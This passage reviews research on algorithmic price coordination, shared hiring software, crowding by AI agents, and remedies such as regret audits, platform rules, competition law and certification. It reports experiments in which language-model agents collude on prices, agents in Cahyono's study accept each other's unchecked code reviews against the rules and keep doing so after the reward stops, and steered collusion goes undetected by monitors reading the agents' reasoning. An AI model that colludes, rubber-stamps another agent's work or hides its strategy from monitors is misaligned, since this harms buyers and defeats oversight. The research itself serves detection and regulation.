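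In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim try to tell these cases apart for American apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns than other buildings, so some of the software's effect was a faster response to the market. But a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord maximises its own. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of about 4.2 million apartments.

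The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated a larger cost for 2023, at $70 a month for the average apartment whose landlord used such software, or $3.8 billion in total. Both estimates compare actual rents with those a model predicts under competition, so they depend on assumptions such as how readily tenants would move to another building.

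A shared program can also benefit buyers at a seller's expense. Assad and colleagues cite a study of online advertising by Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti, in which rival advertisers who bid through the same intermediaries paid lower prices, and the platform earned less.

Shared software may also have contributed to higher margins in the German petrol market. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. The price data do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. The higher margins where all the stations adopted pricing software could therefore reflect one vendor's design, separate programs that learned to avoid undercutting each other, or both.

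### Rejected by every employer

Employers that share a hiring vendor may reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which asks applicants to play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed.

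For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. The researchers treat these as rejections because a position received about 2,400 applications on average, far too many for people to read.

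Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or about 21, received no recommendation. Of the 35,712 who applied to four positions, 10% received none.

Some people would fail everywhere even if the decisions had nothing to do with one another. To find out how many, the researchers imagined sending a different, randomly chosen applicant to each position on a person's list. If s_j is the share of applicants recommended for position j, the chance that nobody on such a list is recommended is

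(1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_k)

If three positions rejected 50%, 40% and 30% of applicants independently, 6% of people who applied to all three would be rejected by all three (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). The researchers' benchmark is the average of this product over everyone who applied to k positions. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected by all ten. The observed rates of rejection from every position were above the more exact benchmark for every number of applications.

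The employers' decisions were correlated because an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and different models often weighed them in similar ways. In rare cases two employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. This correlation does not require the models to learn simultaneously or react to one another, since a model would give the same game results the same score whatever other employers had decided.

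The cause may lie partly in the applicants. If some people really are better suited to most jobs, employers that judge them separately will also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the chance benchmark predicted the number of people rejected everywhere quite accurately. But Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that could make real applicants fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the correlation at pymetrics came from its software.

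The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so nobody was rejected for every job. In a more realistic test, people applied only to positions connected to their own through shared applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

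Combining results from many employers can hide problems at particular ones. Under the usual American guideline, a group's selection rate prompts scrutiny if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap too small to prompt scrutiny. But when the researchers tested positions one by one, 10.6% of the positions fell below the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those positions.

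A shared vendor does not necessarily leave more people without work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An employer whose first choice has taken another job can hire the runner-up, even if both employers rank the candidates identically. The choice of algorithms does affect who misses out, and a shared algorithm that undervalues a person will do so at every employer. Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate and so explores too little. They also acknowledge that searches may fail when all employers pursue the same people, as with the shippers that crowded onto one carrier.

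### More applications for the same jobs

AI tools that write applications let people apply for many jobs with little effort. In June 2025, *The New York Times* reported that LinkedIn was receiving an average of 11,000 applications a minute, up more than 45% from a year earlier. The figure includes applications written without AI, and people also apply more when jobs are scarce, so it does not show how much of the growth is due to AI.

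An applicant who sends 25 applications instead of 10 is much less likely to be rejected everywhere, but most of that benefit disappears if everyone does the same. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs. If each person applies to 5 jobs, each job draws 50 applications on average, and if each applies to 50, each job draws 500. In both cases 900 people don't get a job, but an employer with 500 applications has more reason to let software reject most of them.

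### Language-model agents

None of these field studies measures what language-model agents do to a market. The German price data end in 2018, the rental data in 2019 and the hiring data in 2022, before companies used such agents widely. All the field evidence on pricing software that Lee reviews concerns older kinds of program.

The method that worked in Germany may also be hard to repeat for sellers that use language-model agents. It identified stations that had adopted pricing software by a lasting change in how they set prices. A language-model agent may get a new model every few months, and each replacement could change how the seller sets prices as abruptly as the original switch did.

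## What deployers, market operators and lawmakers can do

The owner of an agent controls how it learns but not which other agents it interacts with. A platform can change what every agent on it sees, and lawmakers can set rules for both owners and platforms. Researchers have tested some of the measures available to each group, nearly always in simulated markets, while the rest are still proposals.

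### Testing a purchasing agent before it buys

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to order a pallet of cardboard boxes every day. Forty buyers, each needing one pallet a day, share four suppliers that can each deliver 15 a day. Supplier A charges $100 and the others charge $104. A buyer whose supplier has run out pays $130 for an urgent delivery from elsewhere. The average cost is lowest, at $102.50, when 15 buyers use A and 25 use the others.

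The manufacturer can simulate this market before it deploys the agent. An agent that looks for the lowest listed price might give these results:

| Test | What the agents do | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with no other buyers | It uses A | $100 |
| 40 copies | All use A, which fills 15 orders | $118.75 |
| 20 copies and 20 agents on other models | All the copies and half of the others use A | $115 for the copies, $109.50 for the others |
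| 40 copies, with A's capacity cut to 5 | All still use A | $126.25 |

The test with one agent reveals no problem. With 40 copies, all the orders go to one supplier. A buyer that always used B would have paid 104, so each copy has a regret of 14.75 a day. In the mixed market, the average over all 40 buyers is 112.25, which does not show that the manufacturer's own agents pay more than the others.

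Agents that react to yesterday's shortages could instead swing between A and B, so the tester needs to record daily orders as well as averages. After cutting A's capacity, the tester should restore it and see whether the agents return to A. In the server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, agents on two models did not retry a recovered server until the prompt included the information that it could recover.

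Language-model agents can behave differently in identical markets, so each test needs perhaps twenty runs. The owner should repeat the tests whenever the vendor replaces the model. This sequence is only a proposal, but each step tests for a failure that researchers have observed.

### Spreading out trials and limiting changes

Suppose each of the 40 agents tries a less familiar supplier once every 20 days. If they all follow the same timetable, 40 trial orders may arrive on the same day at a supplier with room for 15. If each agent instead has a 5% chance of making a trial each day, there are two trials a day on average and more than five on only 1.4% of days. A rota would give exactly two trials a day, but the owners would have to agree on it. Putting private random numbers in the agents' prompts can also spread orders out, though this doesn't work with every model.

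Sellers have another reason to randomise the timing of their price tests. When two sellers' tests coincide, both underestimate how many customers they would lose by raising prices.

Limits work best when they apply to the total change over a period. The prices of the 23-million-dollar textbook rose by 27% a day, so a daily limit of 30% would never have stopped them. A rule requiring a person to approve any rise above 20% in a week would have stopped them on the first day. A purchasing agent could have a similar limit, such as 50% above its average order over the past four weeks. In the Beer Game, a spending limit cut one model's costs by about a fifth.

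The owner bears the cost of its own agent's crowding, so it has a reason to fix it. Exploration is different because other buyers can benefit from it. Suppose a trial of a new supplier costs 10 dollars, and the resulting review saves each of the 40 buyers 3 dollars on average. The group gains 110 dollars, but the buyer that runs the trial loses 7 dollars, so it would rather wait for another buyer to go first.

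The owner of a pricing agent may profit from a result that harms the market. Both coffee brands earn more at 7 dollars than at the competitive price of 5, so neither owner would have a reason to change its agent if a test revealed the higher price.

### Telling agents not to collude

The simplest precaution is to forbid collusion in the prompt. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests this with a small DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. For each prompt, two copies competed in 20 runs of 300 periods each, in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

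| Prompt | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 1% |

The prohibition raised prices and lowered profits, leaving both buyers and sellers worse off. The estimates are imprecise, but they provide no evidence that the prohibition helped buyers. The same prompts worked better with GPT-5.4, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini also responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

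Garra instead added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. With the prompt that had produced the higher prices, the price index fell from 0.57 without the warning to 0.24 with it, over seven runs of each version. Prices still ended above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the warning, so an owner that relies on such an instruction needs to check the prices its agent sets.

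### When collusion outlasts its cause

An owner may discover the problem only after the agents have been colluding for some time. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether removing the incentive or replacing an agent would then stop them. In the experiment, which did not involve a market, two agents each checked a piece of computer code for bugs, then decided whether to accept the other's check. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading a complete log of the other's work. The log was always too long for the short messages the agents could send, so every acceptance broke the rules, but correct acceptances earned points.

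After a pair of agents had twice accepted each other's work, Cahyono saved their history and restarted from it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each model. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still broke the rule.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
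| Each violation costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent produced mixed results. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its partner kept breaking it in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model. With the reward, the pair usually began to collude again, and did so within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. Trained Q-learners, by contrast, lost most of their profit gain when they met a new partner.

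Repairing the message channel so it could carry complete logs ended the problem immediately. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

Pricing agents that keep notes might also carry an old strategy into a new situation, but Cahyono's experiment can't confirm this. New agents did not start out competitive in either of the two market settings he tried, so neither provided a usable test. An owner that rewrites only the prompt should still check whether the agent's notes preserve the old strategy. Erasing the notes also destroys any useful information the agent has gathered.

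### Auditing a seller's regret

An outside auditor has a harder task than the owner because it may not know the seller's costs, the rivals' strategies or how the seller's software works. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that doesn't require exact knowledge of any of these. The auditor estimates the seller's swap regret from the seller's records, and the seller passes if that regret is low for at least one plausible cost.

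Let x_t(p) be what the seller would have sold at price p in round t, π_t(p) the probability that its algorithm gave to that price, and c its cost per unit. The regret is

R(c) = max_σ (1/T) Σ_t Σ_p π_t(p) [(σ(p) − c) x_t(σ(p)) − (p − c) x_t(p)]

where σ is any rule that replaces each price by another. The seller must log the price it charged, its sales and the probabilities. From these, the auditor can estimate sales at the other prices. If the algorithm charges 6 dollars in a random tenth of rounds, each of those rounds counts ten times in the estimate of what 6 would have sold.

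Suppose a seller with a cost of 2 dollars a unit charges 8 dollars in 90% of rounds and 6 in the rest. At 8 dollars it sells an average of 0.4 units a round and earns 2.40, and at 6 dollars it sells 0.9 units and earns 3.60. Replacing 8 with 6 would add 1.20 in 90% of rounds, so its regret is an average of 1.08 a round and it fails.

The same seller passes if the auditor would also accept a cost of 4.40 as plausible, because at that cost both prices earn 1.44 a round and the regret is zero. A principal that overstates its costs to its own agent, as both coffee brands have a reason to do, could keep prices high and still pass. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. Hartline and colleagues suggest that when a platform supplies the pricing software, it could log the costs that sellers enter, so that the auditor can test for regret at those costs.

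The original audit requires the algorithm to have some chance of choosing each permitted price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tries. If the seller in the example always charged 6, the auditor would have to assume that the seller could have sold just as much at 7. The seller would then appear to lose 0.90 a round by not charging 7, and would need to try that price occasionally to pass the audit.

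The refined paper also gives a stronger reason to use swap regret. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner and both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, although neither has any ordinary regret. This could not happen if both had low swap regret. A regulator has to audit every seller, though, because a learner can pass the audit while its rival, which would fail, keeps prices high by drawing them at random.

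The audit would also catch the pair of UCB sellers that reached high prices through matching tests, because it does not depend on finding threats of punishment. It would also fail sellers that are just bad at pricing, which Hartline and colleagues consider acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain. A more practical obstacle is that their theoretical guarantee requires a lot of data, so the audit suits busy online markets better than a petrol station that changes its price a few times a day.

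### Retraining one seller

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tests for collusion by freezing one Q-learning seller's strategy and retraining the other from scratch. The reasoning is that a seller that can learn to collude can also learn to take advantage of a colluding rival. In simulations, retraining raised the second seller's profit if the two had been colluding, but made no difference if the rival always charged the competitive price.

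This test would be hard to run in a real market, because the retrained seller would lose money on random prices and every rival would have to stop learning. Courthoud therefore also retrained sellers on their own past records. After collusion, the retrained sellers chose more competitive prices, but the profit results were noisy, and the rise in profit was not significant in the market with the original sellers.

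The test may also miss stable collusion. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' main sessions, prices were high even though each seller was already playing an exact best reply, so retraining could not have improved its strategy.

In Courthoud's other experiment, sellers that saw only their own past prices still reached high prices, which complicates proposals to restrict what pricing software may observe. After a seller was forced to cut its price, it cut further before returning to the old level, in effect punishing itself. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) nevertheless supports limits on data. It finds that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information they use.

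An auditor who can query a copy of the software has more options, including the paired test of forced price cuts. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) queries frozen pricing programs for the prices they would charge after every combination of prices, then draws an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow. Among Q-learners, profits tended to be higher when many routes passed through one combination or many arrows led directly into the combination where prices settle. The method needs no data on profits or demand, but nobody has shown that it works for language-model agents, whose answers can vary.

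### Limiting applications and recommendations

A platform can reduce crowding by limiting how many options each participant pursues. Suppose 100 people apply at random for 100 jobs. If each person sends one application, about 37 jobs receive none. That number falls to about 13 with two applications each and to less than one, on average, with five. Applications beyond the fifth mainly give employers more to read.

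In *Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (2021), Nick Arnosti, Ramesh Johari and Yash Kanoria model a market where people send applications that nobody reads and employers spend time screening candidates who have already taken other jobs. They show that limiting applications can benefit one or both sides. If software agents apply, the limit would have to count applications per person, because one person could run several agents.

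*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related measure in New York City, where a central algorithm matches pupils to more than 900 high-school programmes. The city gives applicants estimates of their chances of admission, where "High" means at least 99%. In simulations, recommending pupils every suitable programme where they had a "High" chance sharply reduced those chances once many pupils followed the advice. The researchers therefore capped how many pupils would be recommended each programme, aiming to keep acceptance rates at 80% or more.

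In a randomised trial, 16.4% of the 444 pupils who received recommendations applied to a recommended programme. Among 822 pupils in the control group, 10.5% applied to one that the system would have recommended to them. In the treatment group 5.6% won a place, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. No recommended programme rejected a pupil in the treatment group. The trial shows that pupils used the advice, but it is weaker evidence for the cap, since advice to 444 pupils might have caused little crowding even without a cap.

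Disclosing free capacity, which helped shippers in the freight simulation, is another option when participants can still change their choices.

### Sending customers to sellers that cut prices

A platform can also make price cuts more profitable. In the coffee example, a brand that cuts its price from 7 to 5.50 sells 9 units instead of 6 and gains 4.50 for the day. If the platform also moved the brand to the top of the page and this brought in 3 more customers, the gain would be 18. A rival would then need five days at the competitive price to deter the cut, instead of two.

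Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules for which sellers a platform makes prominent in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). In theory, giving cheaper sellers more prominence can lower prices even if sellers value future profits almost as much as current ones. In simulations, however, Q-learning sellers could get around simple rules by taking turns attracting demand. Rules that also considered past prices, and favoured some sellers over others, worked better. Keppo and colleagues point out that language-model agents may need different measures.

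### Enforcing market rules

Operators can also fine or suspend sellers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written prohibition with enforced rules in a market where two firms choose how much to make of two products. The market comes from an earlier experiment. Each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and the price of a product is 100 minus half its total output.

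At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, it makes 60 units and sells them for 70 each. Each firm's profit then rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round.

The experiment tested three models, paired with copies of themselves and with each other, in a total of 90 runs under each arrangement. In the enforced version, software checked for firms that specialised more than expected. It issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The agents read a notice about their status every round.

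| Arrangement | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 5.6% |

The prohibition had no reliable effect. Division was somewhat worse with it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents, although Keppo and colleagues had found that the model responded to similar instructions in a pricing game.

A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if

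probability of the fine × size of the fine ≥ extra profit from collusion

In this market the extra profit is about 356 a round. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which exceeds that profit if the fine is certain. If the chance of being fined is only one in two, the expected fine falls to 315, which is too low. A 75% fine would still be enough at those odds, because the expected fine would be 675.

The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one sanction. The results probably overstate the benefit to buyers because the researchers scored collusion using the same signs that the software punished. Firms might learn to keep prices high without showing those signs.

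Garra tested a hidden charge that grew with the amount and duration of overpricing, which lowered the price index from 0.57 to 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the warning. But Garra calculated the charge from a known demand formula, which a real operator would have to estimate. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around the old competitive level had an even larger effect than the charge, lowering the agents' average price to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.38. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested fines set by another copy of the sellers' own model, which worked less well, reducing the profit gain only from 44% to 39%.

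### Competition law

American law generally does not prohibit tacit collusion by itself. The Sherman Act of 1890 targets agreements that restrain trade, and in *Brooke Group* (1993) the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful. Hartline and colleagues explain that courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone are not enough. One reason is that a judge could hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Two agents that separately learn not to undercut each other may therefore harm buyers without breaking the law.

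The case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, concerns shared data. The US Department of Justice sued in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, may train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The law firm Shoosmiths treats this settlement and another proposed in late 2025 as guides for companies that build or buy pricing tools. The settlements are less useful as guides for separate agents that use only public prices.

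California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing software that several businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring, because a plaintiff need not allege facts that rule out independent decisions. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* argues that the law leaves a gap where AI raises prices through apparently independent decisions. It is also unclear whether two shops that separately prompt the same language model are using a shared tool.

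New York prohibits landlords from using software that combines data from several landlords to coordinate rents. A separate New York law requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. These laws are much narrower than a complete ban on algorithms, although *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) lists California and New York measures among proposals for such a ban.

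European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so enforcers can act on looser forms of coordination. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that an EU official named McCallum described a large screening exercise that found possible warning signs in algorithmic pricing. But EU law lets firms adapt independently to their competitors' prices, so it may not cover agents whose only contact is through the market.

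British law uses the same concept. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made algorithmic collusion a priority in its draft plan for 2026–27. Early in 2026 it began investigating three hotel chains and the provider of a data tool over suspected sharing of sensitive information, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Paul, Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses* calls the investigation the CMA's first substantial action over information sharing through algorithms. Like the RealPage case, it involves a shared service.

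Some researchers want the law to judge pricing results directly. Hartline recommends requiring sellers' algorithms to have low swap regret. Another idea is a safe harbour, which would protect sellers from liability if their software passes an approved statistical test.

### Certifying agents before they enter a market

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents that reason in writing to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect a market. Regulators would presume that such agents collude, and the firms that use them would have to show otherwise. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them.

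An investigator who reads only the agents' written reasoning could miss collusion. The paper's main evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers compared moments that led to higher or lower profits, derived a pattern of internal activity from the difference, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. This moved the average profit gain from 1% to 78%, but seven language models that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the change. However, the researchers had altered the model artificially, and in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, changing an agent's written plans did change its prices.

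Critics could object that these markets are small and artificial. The paper argues that stable competitors, predictable demand and other features of real markets should make collusion easier. This is only partly convincing, because real markets can also have more sellers and different kinds of software, both of which lowered prices in some experiments. The paper also treats any profit above the competitive level as collusion, although poor exploration can also produce such profits.

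Another objection is that software should be free to follow competitors' prices because people can legally do so. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult and courts cannot easily prevent it, and that AI makes colluding no longer difficult. The experiments do not yet show that AI has this effect in most markets. The paper's argument is stronger against the claim that existing law is sufficient, because a prosecutor may find no message, instruction or reasoning that reveals an agreement.

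Competition between AI vendors may not solve the problem, because vendors have little reason to prevent high prices if their customers profit from them. Later monitoring could work without evidence of intent if regulators used the regret audit, which the paper does not include among its alternatives.

A certificate would also depend on the rivals used in the test. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, patient agents kept prices high against a copy of themselves but not against a trained Q-learner. A regulator would have to choose which rivals to include and decide whether a new model or prompt requires a new test. A regret audit avoids the choice of rivals because it uses records from the real market, but customers have already paid the prices in those records.
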